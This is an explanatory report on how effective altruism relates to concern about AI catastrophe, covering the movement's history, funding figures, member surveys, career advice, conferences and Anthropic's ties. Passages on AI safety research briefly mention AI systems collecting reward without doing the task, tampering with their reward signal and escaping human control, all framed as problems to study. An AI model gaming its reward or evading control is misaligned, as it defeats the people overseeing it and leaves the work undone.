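# Effective altruism and concern about AI catastrophe: how the public links them and how to tell them apart

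## What effective altruism is and how AI risk became one of its causes

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and then acts on them. Its followers give money or devote their careers to several broad problems, which they call cause areas. The main ones include global health, farmed animal welfare, pandemics and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and this report is mainly concerned with catastrophic harm. Many people now mistake the movement and this one cause for the same thing, which is easy to do because the two are linked.

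*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, defines effective altruism by four principles: caring how much good an action does, giving no extra weight to people because they are near or similar, staying open to evidence, and accepting that resources spent on one thing cannot go to another. Anyone who applies these principles counts as taking part, whichever problem they choose. The introduction lists pandemic prevention, medical supplies for poor countries, AI alignment (getting AI systems to further human values), factory farming and better decision-making as examples, and says the focus "could easily change".

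### From a drowning child to a choice of charities

Effective altruism has its intellectual roots in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), an essay the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote while refugees were starving in East Bengal. Singer started from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He added that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. The principle applies regardless of distance, so a stranger on another continent has the same claim to help as the child next door. It also applies regardless of how many other people could help, so a person at the pond is still obliged to act when other bystanders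 do nothing.

Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, though most people treat it as generosity. He considered the objection, which he traced to Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that a moral code too far above ordinary capacities would lead people to stop following it altogether. He answered that what people can bring themselves to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. He also offered a weaker principle, which would not require people to give up anything morally significant, and thought even that would transform the lives of the well-off.

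A donor who accepts a duty to give still has to choose a charity. Eight friends who worked in finance tried to work out how to do this in their spare time, but private foundations refused to share what they had learned. In 2007, as GiveWell's *Our Story* recounts, two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and turned the project into a full-time charity evaluator. Existing ratings had looked at factors such as overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP in an October 2026 explainer carried by The Standard. GiveWell asked how much good a charity did, and the differences were very large. By its research, insecticide-treated bed nets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one.

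Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can in November 2009, after Singer and others had inspired Ord to pledge much of his income. It asks people to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, followed in 2011 with advice on careers. The two groups needed a legal umbrella organisation, and in December 2011 their organisers voted on what to call it. MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, recalled that the term then in use for people like themselves was "super-hardcore do-gooder". The organisers chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" over names including "Rational Altruist Community" and "Evidence-based Charity Association". They intended the Centre to have no public presence, but the name spread, helped by Singer's 2013 TED talk.

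### Comparing causes

Comparing charities within global health soon raises the question of whether global health is the right field to be in. Effective altruists try to be cause-neutral about this: they choose among causes by how much good can be done, with no prior commitment to any one of them. The usual tool breaks the good that one more person or dollar would do into three factors. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them roughly as follows:

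- Scale: how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem.
- Solvability, or tractability: what fraction of the problem a doubling of the effort would solve.
- Neglectedness: how few resources already go towards it, since early money usually finds the best opportunities.

If the units are set up properly, multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Because problems differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and then adds the scores. Cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer scores higher on scale. About $300 billion a year goes to global health and less than $100 million to fighting factory farming, a more than thousandfold difference in neglectedness.

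The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are often contestable. Health statistics are enough to compare malaria with cancer, but comparing malaria with human extinction requires a judgement about how many years of healthy life a reduction in extinction risk is worth. The 80,000 Hours rubric gives a 1% cut in the risk of extinction the same score as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and invites readers with other values to define scale differently. Two cause-neutral people can therefore use the same method honestly and choose different causes, such as buying bed nets or studying AI.

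### How AI entered

Effective altruism's worry about AI came largely from the neighbouring rationalist community, an online network that grew up around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and prizes careful reasoning about evidence and probability. Its main forum is LessWrong. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and he co-founded the AI safety research institute now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the Wikipedia article reproduced as doc.surf's *effective altruism*, the rationalists, the GiveWell circle and the Oxford giving and careers groups began to converge in the later 2000s. Yudkowsky had already used the phrase "effective altruist" once in 2007, four years before the Oxford vote.

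AI came to look like a cause for altruists because of an argument about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any disaster on a world scale, whether or not it would end humanity. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* sets out the argument, which starts from the idea that future people matter. Leaving broken glass in a forest is no less bad if the child who steps on it does so in a hundred years. There may be a great many future people, since 100 million years would hold a million generations at one per century. They cannot vote or buy anything, so politics and markets neglect them. If only people alive today count, a nuclear war that kills everybody is about 1% worse than one that kills 99% of people and is followed by civilisation's recovery.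 If all later generations count too, it is enormously worse.

That reasoning belongs to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. It extends Singer's point about distance from space to time, but it needs more premises than the pond example did. A reader may doubt that people who never come to exist have lost anything, or that anyone today can steer events so far ahead. Someone with either doubt still has reason to worry about AI, because a disaster within a few decades would kill people who are already alive. In his 2026 column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer wrote that he had never been an AI doomer and had often objected to what he saw as excessive attention to extinction among some effective altruists. He nonetheless thinks that controlling AI is urgent and no longer a long-term question.

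The decisive institutional changes came in 2016. The movement's main funder was then Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By its own account in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, it began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI risk would become a major priority.

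Karnofsky used the same three factors to make his case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On importance, he estimated at least a 10% chance that within twenty years someone would develop AI as transformative as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He worried about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. On neglectedness, he counted only a few organisations devoted to the problem, most of them with ties to effective altruism. Tractability had been his biggest reservation, but conversations convinced him that researchers could already study useful technical problems, such as how to ensure that a system that learns from rewards doesn't tamper with its own reward signal. He still called much of the reasoning highly debatable, and he mainly committed senior staff time, without promising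 very large grants that year.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, explained that he first encountered the idea of AI risk in 2007 and assumed that experts had good reasons for ignoring it. For years he thought of it as "a strange preoccupation of the EA community". He then got to know AI researchers and saw how they received Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This convinced him that no established field had the relevant expertise and that effective altruists had been early to something important.

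80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known careers service, reached a similar position in the same year. It had started with global poverty, looked into factory farming, and then turned to future generations. Its 2016 ranking of ten areas, recorded in Effective Altruism Concepts' *80 000 hours focus area recommendations*, put AI risk first and health in developing countries last, and rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising. That gap, six points on a logarithmic scale, held only under the organisation's baseline assumptions, which readers could change in an accompanying quiz. Still, the ranking gave young people seeking career advice a fairly clear message that AI risk was the top priority. In 2025 the organisation made AI the focus of its strategy.

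The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that AI was the point all along, and some of the old forum posts collected there are awkward for the movement. In 2011 an influential member advised talking about "lives saved" in public and discussing extinction risk only with committed members. In 2012 MacAskill wrote that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, existential risk dwarfs global poverty. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered to him only as a way of drawing people towards "the actual plot". These posts are good evidence that several leading figures put extinction risk first well before 2016, and that some of them favoured keeping quiet about it, but much weaker evidence that the founders planned from the start to deceive donors. Karnofsky, who helped direct the largest pot of money, was a sceptic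 for much of that period, and Singer, whose essay inspired the Oxford founders, never put AI first.

### FTX, and three errors to keep apart

FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of a fraud that took about $10 billion from customers and investors. He had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and he explained his career by the movement's idea of "earning to give", which means making a fortune to donate it. Critics could therefore argue that he was applying the movement's philosophy by treating good ends as an excuse for theft, and people have associated him with the movement ever since.

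Bankman-Fried was also an early investor in Anthropic, an AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns about the technology. The investment is an association, meaning a true link between EA and AI safety through ideas, money, organisations or people, and journalists have good reason to report it. Conflation means treating EA and concern about AI catastrophe as one thing, so that facts about one are taken as facts about the other. It would be conflation to conclude from the investment that Amodei must be an effective altruist, which he denies, or that his warnings must be a swindle. Conflation comes in three forms.

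1. Taking the movement for the cause: "EA is AI safety." Someone hears that a friend works for an EA charity and assumes she studies AI, when in fact she distributes bed nets. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists that Singer cites, 61% would have put the movement's resources into present human and animal suffering, and 35% leaned towards long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Singer adds that concern about AI has grown a good deal since.

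2. Taking the cause for the movement: "Whoever fears AI is an effective altruist." In September 2026 the US defence department posted an official's attack on Amodei's call for slower AI development under a caption about the dangerous ideology of effective altruism. Yet 66% of American adults agreed in an Ipsos poll published that March that AI development should slow down. The movement counts its own followers in the tens of thousands.

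3. Carrying reputation across: FTX's fraud counted against AI safety, or AI alarm counted against malaria charities. A legislator votes down a safety test for AI models because Bankman-Fried was a crook, or a donor stops paying for bed nets because talk of extinction sounds absurd. The fraud has no bearing on whether the test would catch anything, and forecasts about AI have none on whether nets stop mosquitoes.

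It is sometimes fair to extend blame for the fraud beyond the people who committed it. If a habit of reasoning helped to cause the fraud, people who reason the same way about AI should answer for that habit, and an organisation that took Bankman-Fried's money should answer for how it checked its donors. A good reputation can spread too. Weiss-Blatt complains that AI work borrows credibility from poverty relief, and that narrower complaint is fair, because saving lives with bed nets is not evidence that a forecast about AI is right.

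## Establish the real links: ideas, money, organisations and people

Effective altruists supplied part of the moral argument for AI safety, most of its charitable money and many of its recruits. All of this is on the public record, so an organiser who tells a journalist that the two are unrelated is wrong and can expect to be corrected. Some of these links are more extensive than others, though, and people who know about one tend to assume the rest.

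### Ideas

The fear that machines might escape human control is older than effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that as machines became more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance would draw nearer. He wrote it twelve years before Singer wrote about the drowning child. Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, according to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of the field's history. The Oxford organisers didn't vote on the name "effective altruism" until 2011.

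*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned their philosophical worry into a list of technical problems. An AI system might cause harmful side effects while pursuing its goal, collect its reward without doing the task, explore dangerously while learning, or fail when conditions change. People might also be unable to supervise it on work too long or too hard for them to check. *Mind the Gap!* also says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field's direction.

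That influence is mainly on people's motives. Effective altruism gave people a reason to spend their careers or fortunes on these problems ahead of others, but the problems can be stated and studied without it. For example, an engineer doesn't need a view on how much people in the distant future matter to work on stopping a system from cheating on its reward.

The field has also moved away from its philosophical beginnings. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, foundational and strategic work falls from 67% of recorded events between 2005 and 2013 to 6% between 2024 and mid-2026, while technical work rises to about 60%. These percentages are rough, since the first period contains only nine events and the compiler searched recent years much more thoroughly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a clearer sign of the change. Safety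 researchers helped develop it, and it is now a standard way to train AI models. The dataset's count of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

### Which cause gets more of the money?

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, cites funding as evidence that EA is about more than AI. He conceded in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis. But for many years, he said, "global health and development gets much more money than AI".

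The best figures for testing this come from Giving What We Can, which surveys more than 70 organisations that direct donations on effective altruist principles. Moore (2026) estimated in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that these organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The split by cause is approximate, and the spreadsheet behind it is private.

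| Funder, 2025 | Money moved | Global health | Catastrophic risks | Animal welfare | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organisations | about $2 billion | 50% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% | not listed |
| GiveWell | about $490 million | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone else | about $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |

On these figures, global health received about $1 billion and catastrophic risks about $600 million. AI received only part of the $600 million, because that category also covers pandemics and other disasters. Robinson's claim therefore holds for 2025, by roughly two to one.

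Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, commits about as much to global health as to AI safety. Its 35% for global health comes to roughly $350 million, and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) at $351 million. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified the fund's 89 grantees from their websites and put about $29 million of $34 million, or 86%, under AI. A grantee of this fund and a grantee of GiveWell could therefore give conflicting descriptions of "EA money", each accurate to their own experience.

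The answer also changes from year to year. A simple way to track this is to compare GiveWell's grants, which all go to global health and development, with Coefficient's commitments to AI.

| Year | GiveWell, all grants | Coefficient Giving, AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $397 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $427 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | may approach or exceed $1 billion | on track for over $1 billion |

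The GiveWell column comes from GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Both organisations are growing very fast. In February, GiveWell (2026) was still aiming for at least $500 million this year. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Neither column is complete. Coefficient also funds global health and says it is increasing that giving significantly in 2026, though it doesn't say by how much. Other donors are giving more to AI safety too. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, forecasts $350 million for AI safety in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $100 million from the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic. AI may well receive more than global health this year.

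Robinson's "much more" was fair for a long time, and still fair in 2025, but it was out of date by November 2026, when Robinson said it. In 2021, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, spent $81.7 million on technical AI safety, the most it had spent in any year up to then according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, while GiveWell was moving about $200 million a year from other donors.

### Why the totals disagree

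William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, writes in Compact that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave $1.25 billion in 2025. Moore's total is $2 billion. Both could be right, because there is no agreed list of which funders count. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data*, first concluded that the movement's grantmaking had been falling since 2022, but withdrew the conclusion after readers pointed to missing data. Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. One reader added that many funders outside the movement support the same charities, so any list of "EA funders" is partly arbitrary.

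Adding Coefficient's and GiveWell's global health totals together counts some money twice, because Coefficient supplied $128 million of the money that GiveWell granted in its 2025 year. The amount raised also differs from the amount granted. GiveWell raised $616 million in that year and directed $427 million. Annual totals can also include commitments that cover several years. Coefficient's 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, and a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

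Some grants fit two categories. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises $10–30 million from Coefficient for work on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Coefficient runs this as a global health programme, but a critic could just as reasonably call it AI spending. The sum is too small to change the overall picture of funding, but anyone who quotes a figure should give the year and the funder, and say whether the money was raised, committed or spent.

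### How much each field depends on EA money

If effective altruists gave about $1 billion to global health in 2025, that would be about a third of one percent of the $300 billion a year that 80,000 Hours counts for the whole field. Most people who work in global health will never handle money from effective altruists.

AI safety's charitable funding, by contrast, comes overwhelmingly from EA-linked donors. The 2025 grants in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million, and roughly 70% of that came from Coefficient. Nearly all the rest came from funders that Moore also counts as part of effective giving, including Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, Coefficient and these funders would supply a little over four-fifths of the roughly $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Their share is falling partly because the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that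 owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses, and some money appears in more than one row, but no plausible correction would change the overall conclusion.

The money also comes from very few people. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. So about four-fifths of the money from the movement's biggest funder came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The spending therefore reflects their priorities and those of the staff who advise them much more than the views of ordinary members.

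Philanthropy is only part of what the world spends on AI safety, because AI companies pay for their own safety teams and several governments run institutes. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but its dataset evidently misses most of the philanthropy and so doesn't support that conclusion. Its itemised grants from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026 come to about $335 million, which is less than Coefficient alone committed in 2025. For governments, the dataset counts $159 million from Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million from the British research agency ARIA and smaller amounts from Canada, Australia and the United States. There is no good public total for company spending, so nobody can say what share of all AI safety work effective altruists pay for.

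A grant gives a funder influence, so it is reasonable to look for signs of it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a dispute over a survey that asked AI researchers about existential risk. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and some researchers suspected that the movement had influenced the framing of the questions. Grace, the survey's lead researcher, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The funding is a good reason to read the questions closely, but it can't show that the answers are wrong. A grant also doesn't make the recipient part of the movement. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but OpenAI did not become an effective altruist organisation.

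### Institutions that newcomers pass through

In spring 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton began the most detailed outside study of the overlap, examining where AI safety's ideas came from and how they spread. According to *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023), the team read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their connections to longtermism and effective altruism. It then identified the research, fellowships, community work and institutions that funders were paying for, and described what the money had produced.

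The full study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in 2024. It argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The authors examined four places where this happens:

- Web forums and career advice. A student who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* finds a forum full of people discussing it, and then a careers service that points to jobs.
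- Forecasting. Professional forecasters predict when a model will reach some benchmark. If a model gets there early, some in the field take it as a sign that safety research needs more money.
- Research papers, on topics such as alignment and the unexpected abilities of larger models.
- Prize competitions, with pools of up to $1 million, which organisers increasingly attach to mainstream computer science conferences.

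Ahmed reports that most advocates of AI safety came from the effective altruist, existential risk and longtermist communities, a point she first heard in a talk by Sam Bowman, a New York University professor then on leave at Anthropic. She adds that a growing number of newcomers are not affiliated with these ideas but must pass through institutions that the same culture has shaped. A programmer might take an introductory course, win a fellowship and join a research group, all with effective altruist funding, without ever having thought about malaria charities or future generations. The movement would have played a part in this programmer's career, but that would not make the programmer an effective altruist.

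The study is good evidence of how the culture works, but it says less about how far the culture extends because it describes sites and practices and doesn't count people. Researchers who follow the grants in a field where nearly all the grants come from one movement will find institutions shaped by that movement. Safety teams inside companies, or academics with ordinary government funding, would be less visible. The work also began in the year when Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving out money on a large scale, and governments have since become much more active.

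Even so, a closed community can be a problem whoever belongs to it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) builds on the study's finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes rules on documentation and openness so that outsiders can check its claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths in doing so.

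### How many AI safety workers are effective altruists?

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the field this question, though the field's size is roughly known. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 620 full-time technical staff, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the whole field at over a thousand people in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. 80,000 Hours attributes much of that growth to deliberate recruitment and training.

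The closest substitute is a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya, a grantmaker there, reports what they gave as the four biggest influences on their careers. Without being prompted with a list, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and the movement's EA Global and EAGx conferences with 12%. Yudkowsky's writing got 11%, and Singer's got 4%.

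These numbers show that effective altruist institutions brought many people into the work, but they don't measure how many of those people belong to the movement. The funder ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and its respondents included promising people early in their careers, the group such programmes are meant to reach. The answer "university group" is ambiguous because some campuses have separate AI safety groups. People who found their careers through 80,000 Hours may also dislike the movement.

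The career stories Asya collected are just as mixed. Ryan, who co-leads the AI safety training programme MATS, came back to AI safety through effective altruism around 2020 and helped to run a university EA group. Adam joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety team and made most of his close friends there. The summary of his path doesn't mention effective altruism, although Coefficient funds both MATS, where he trained, and Redwood, where he now works.

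### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the company critics most often describe as an arm of the effective altruism movement. Its documented ties to the movement are personal and financial.

- Dario Amodei took Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge as a student, as Moore notes. According to AFP, he is considered a key figure in the movement's early days, though he now distances himself from it.
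- Daniela Amodei, his sister and the company's president, is married to GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. The Standard adds that Karnofsky was once Dario's roommate.
- Besides Bankman-Fried, the early investors included two of AI safety's main donors. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Jaan Tallinn had led its first funding round and that Dustin Moskovitz had taken part.
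- The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Thibeau expects much of it to flow through the movement's institutions. Moore also thinks that many newly rich donors will give this way, but calls both the amount and the timing uncertain.

People from the movement's early circle helped to start and fund Anthropic, but the record doesn't support Thibeau's broader conclusion that the company "was founded on EA principles". Amodei's pledge to give to charity, made to an organisation that began with global poverty, is weak evidence of how Amodei would run an AI company. None of these ties shows that the movement directs Anthropic. It would be hard for the movement to do so, since it has no leader and Robinson's Centre doesn't direct the movement either.

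The investments deserve more attention than the marriage. Moskovitz's fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, some of which go to groups whose research bears on AI companies, including Anthropic. Those groups may be entirely fair, but readers of their work should know that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

### Common claims, checked

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Effective altruists invented the fear of AI." | False | Wiener wrote his warning in 1960, and Bostrom's institute opened six years before the movement chose its name. |
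| "Effective altruism shaped the AI safety field." | True | It gave people a moral reason to enter the field, and its institutions recruited and trained many of them. |
| "Most EA money goes to AI." | False for 2025 | All catastrophic risks together received about 30%, by Moore's estimate. AI's share is rising fast in 2026. |
| "Global health gets much more EA money than AI." | Partly true | This was so for years, and by about two to one in 2025. At Coefficient Giving the two were level in 2025, and across all funders AI may lead in 2026. |
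| "Global health runs on EA money." | False | The movement supplies about a third of one percent. |
| "EA donors pay for most charitable work on AI safety." | True | Their share was over nine-tenths in 2025, going by the grants in *AI safety funder bulletin*. Company and government spending is extra. |
| "People who work on AI safety are effective altruists." | Partly true | Many came through EA programmes, but Ahmed found a growing number with no affiliation, and no representative survey gives a figure. |
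| "Anthropic is an EA company." | Partly true | Several founders and early investors have close ties to the movement. Nothing on record shows that the movement controls the company. |

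## How people inside the movement come to see it as an AI movement

Few members look at the movement's financial accounts. They work out what effective altruism is about from career advice, job and grant adverts, conference programmes, posts on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and the opinions of its leaders. Several of these give AI more prominence than members themselves would.

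### What members want

The best evidence on members' priorities is the EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities. In the 2024 round, the newest with results on causes, about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, 2026) reports that AI risk and global health came out level at the top, with around 70% of respondents calling each a top or near-top priority. AI risk got the highest rating from 35% of respondents, global health from 30%, animal welfare from 21% and biosecurity from 15%.

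Respondents also divided the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. On average they gave 36.6% to helping people in the near term, 35.0% to longtermist causes, 24.3% to animals and 10.0% to everything else. The total exceeds 100% because the researchers averaged each group only over the respondents who answered for it. Singer's figures of 61% and 35% match these averages, so they are shares of resources, not people. The longtermist group included all global catastrophic risks, so AI's share was probably well below 35%. A separate community survey that listed causes one by one put AI at 23.2%, behind global health and development at 29.7%.

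Respondents' self-reported involvement was the best predictor of their priorities, far better than age, sex or student status. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to people in the near term, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%. Someone who donates to a malaria charity and then starts going to meetings will therefore meet people who care more about AI than the average member does, though even the highly engaged would spend most of the resources on other causes.

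These answers are two years old, and AI may well be ahead by now. Its rating has climbed steadily since the survey began in 2015, when global health was the clear favourite.

### The survey that found the opposite

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI alignment research, surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an effective altruist cause. They rated AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. About 45% disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 25% agreed. AE Studio concluded that active members were lukewarm about longtermism.

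David Moss of Rethink Priorities, who works on the EA Survey, replied that his much larger samples showed a divided movement, in which the most engaged people put AI highest. AE Studio suggested that the two surveys differed because its own respondents were more active. Moss tested this on the most active people in his data, who included more than 500 respondents working for effective altruist organisations and more than 800 doing direct work on a cause. Both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity first, so a more active sample should have favoured AI more.

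A more likely explanation is the mix of people AE Studio reached. It recruited from more than ten cause areas, which helps a survey include every cause but doesn't show how large each one is. Imagine a movement in which 60 people work on AI, 20 on health and 20 on animals, and everyone favours their own cause. A survey of everybody would find 60% favouring AI, while a survey of 20 people from each cause would find only a third. AE Studio never said that it used equal quotas, so the size of this effect is unknown, but any recruitment that seeks out the smaller causes will tend to understate support for the larger ones.

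The questions differed too. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and a respondent could call every cause very promising. In Moss's survey, respondents said how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, which comes closer to making them choose between causes. Moss also pointed out that "promising" can suggest something small with room to grow, so people might use it less for a cause that is already large.

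AE Studio also asked its respondents to guess how everyone else would answer, and they expected far more enthusiasm for longtermism than the survey found. AE Studio took this as a sign that members misjudge their own community. But if its sample included too few people focused on AI, the guesses could have been right about the movement as a whole. AE Studio itself noted that the guesses looked more like the results of the 2020 EA Survey. Moss has better evidence on what the most engaged members prioritise.

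The two sides did agree that a sizeable minority thinks the movement has gone too far towards AI and existential risk. When Rethink Priorities asked dissatisfied members for their reasons, 16% gave this one.

### Career advice

Many people meet effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, so members noticed when it changed direction in March 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most kinds of intellectual work. It made the change because it thought that companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, that the risks were significant and that fairly little work had gone into reducing them. Roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would be about AGI. Articles about other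 causes would stay online, but the organisation might not promote them.

Readers raised several objections on the EA Forum:

- 80,000 Hours had spent a decade earning trust as an adviser on many causes. If AI stalled at a level that was impressive but not transformative, it could lose that trust for years. One reader suggested a separate brand for AI careers.
- People often come to the movement through global health or animal welfare, and the new focus might close off that route.
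- The organisation had made the decision without much input from the community.
- The change rested on a forecast, so there should be a way back if the forecast failed. A commenter called untanglerfish asked for a public commitment to return to a broader focus if, say, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030.

Staff answered that the change was smaller than it looked, since they had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years. They admitted that they might lose some of their traditional audience. Binksmith, replying for the organisation, hoped that an explicit focus would make it clearer to readers which problems it considers most pressing.

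That is a good answer to the complaint about trust, because a service that privately thinks AI matters most serves its readers badly by looking neutral. The request for a way back is also reasonable, and a specific commitment would have been easy to make. But neither argument shows that 80,000 Hours represents the whole movement. Its output now reflects its own view of which problem matters most, so anyone who infers the movement's priorities from it will overestimate how much the movement focuses on AI.

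Other services give a very different impression. Some members now send people to Probably Good, a careers organisation that covers many causes. In 2026 a forum user counted 148 jobs it had posted in four days and found only 10 in the AI safety category, though a few others involved AI. Editors choose which jobs to list, so the board probably understates AI's place in the movement by about as much as 80,000 Hours' podcast overstates it.

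### Conference programmes

Robinson took over the Centre for Effective Altruism in early 2024 and soon set out its policy of promoting the movement's principles ahead of any single cause. In *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA*, Robinson wrote that "EA is not AI safety," but also that AI safety had received more of the Centre's attention than other causes and that this would probably continue. A member who heard only one of these points could conclude that EA is an AI movement, or that it isn't, depending on which one they heard.

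The post also contains what seems to be the most recent published breakdown of content at EA Global, the Centre's main conference series. In 2023, a third of the main-stage content was about subjects such as skills or how to compare problems, rather than a particular cause. The rest can be compared with survey respondents' priorities.

| | Existential risk or longtermist causes | Global health or people in the near term | Animals |
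|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global 2023, main-stage content on a specific cause | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Highly engaged members, 2024 | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
| All survey respondents, 2024 | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |

The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain. The main stages gave existential risk a far larger share of the programme than even highly engaged members would have. The 64% covers all existential risks, not only AI, and it falls to about 43% of the main-stage programme when general sessions are counted.

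The Centre doesn't try to match its programme to members' views. Robinson called the community the Centre's "team, not its customers" and argued that the views of people who have thought hard about causes should count for more than a survey average. The Centre devoted its 2024 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area entirely to global catastrophic risks, partly because its funder prioritised them, but the 2025 event there had no such theme.

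A conference programme can also tilt towards AI without anybody planning it. The organisers of one effective altruism conference ended up with 9 sessions on AI and 4 each on animals, global health and biosecurity, a bigger gap than they had aimed for. They had approached 23 potential speakers on AI, 14 on global health and 13 on animals. The AI speakers were slightly less likely to be interested, so the imbalance came from the invitations. One organiser recalled that somebody from AI safety had been helping with the content. Counting invitations early would let organisers correct an imbalance before the schedule is set, when it becomes too late to change much.

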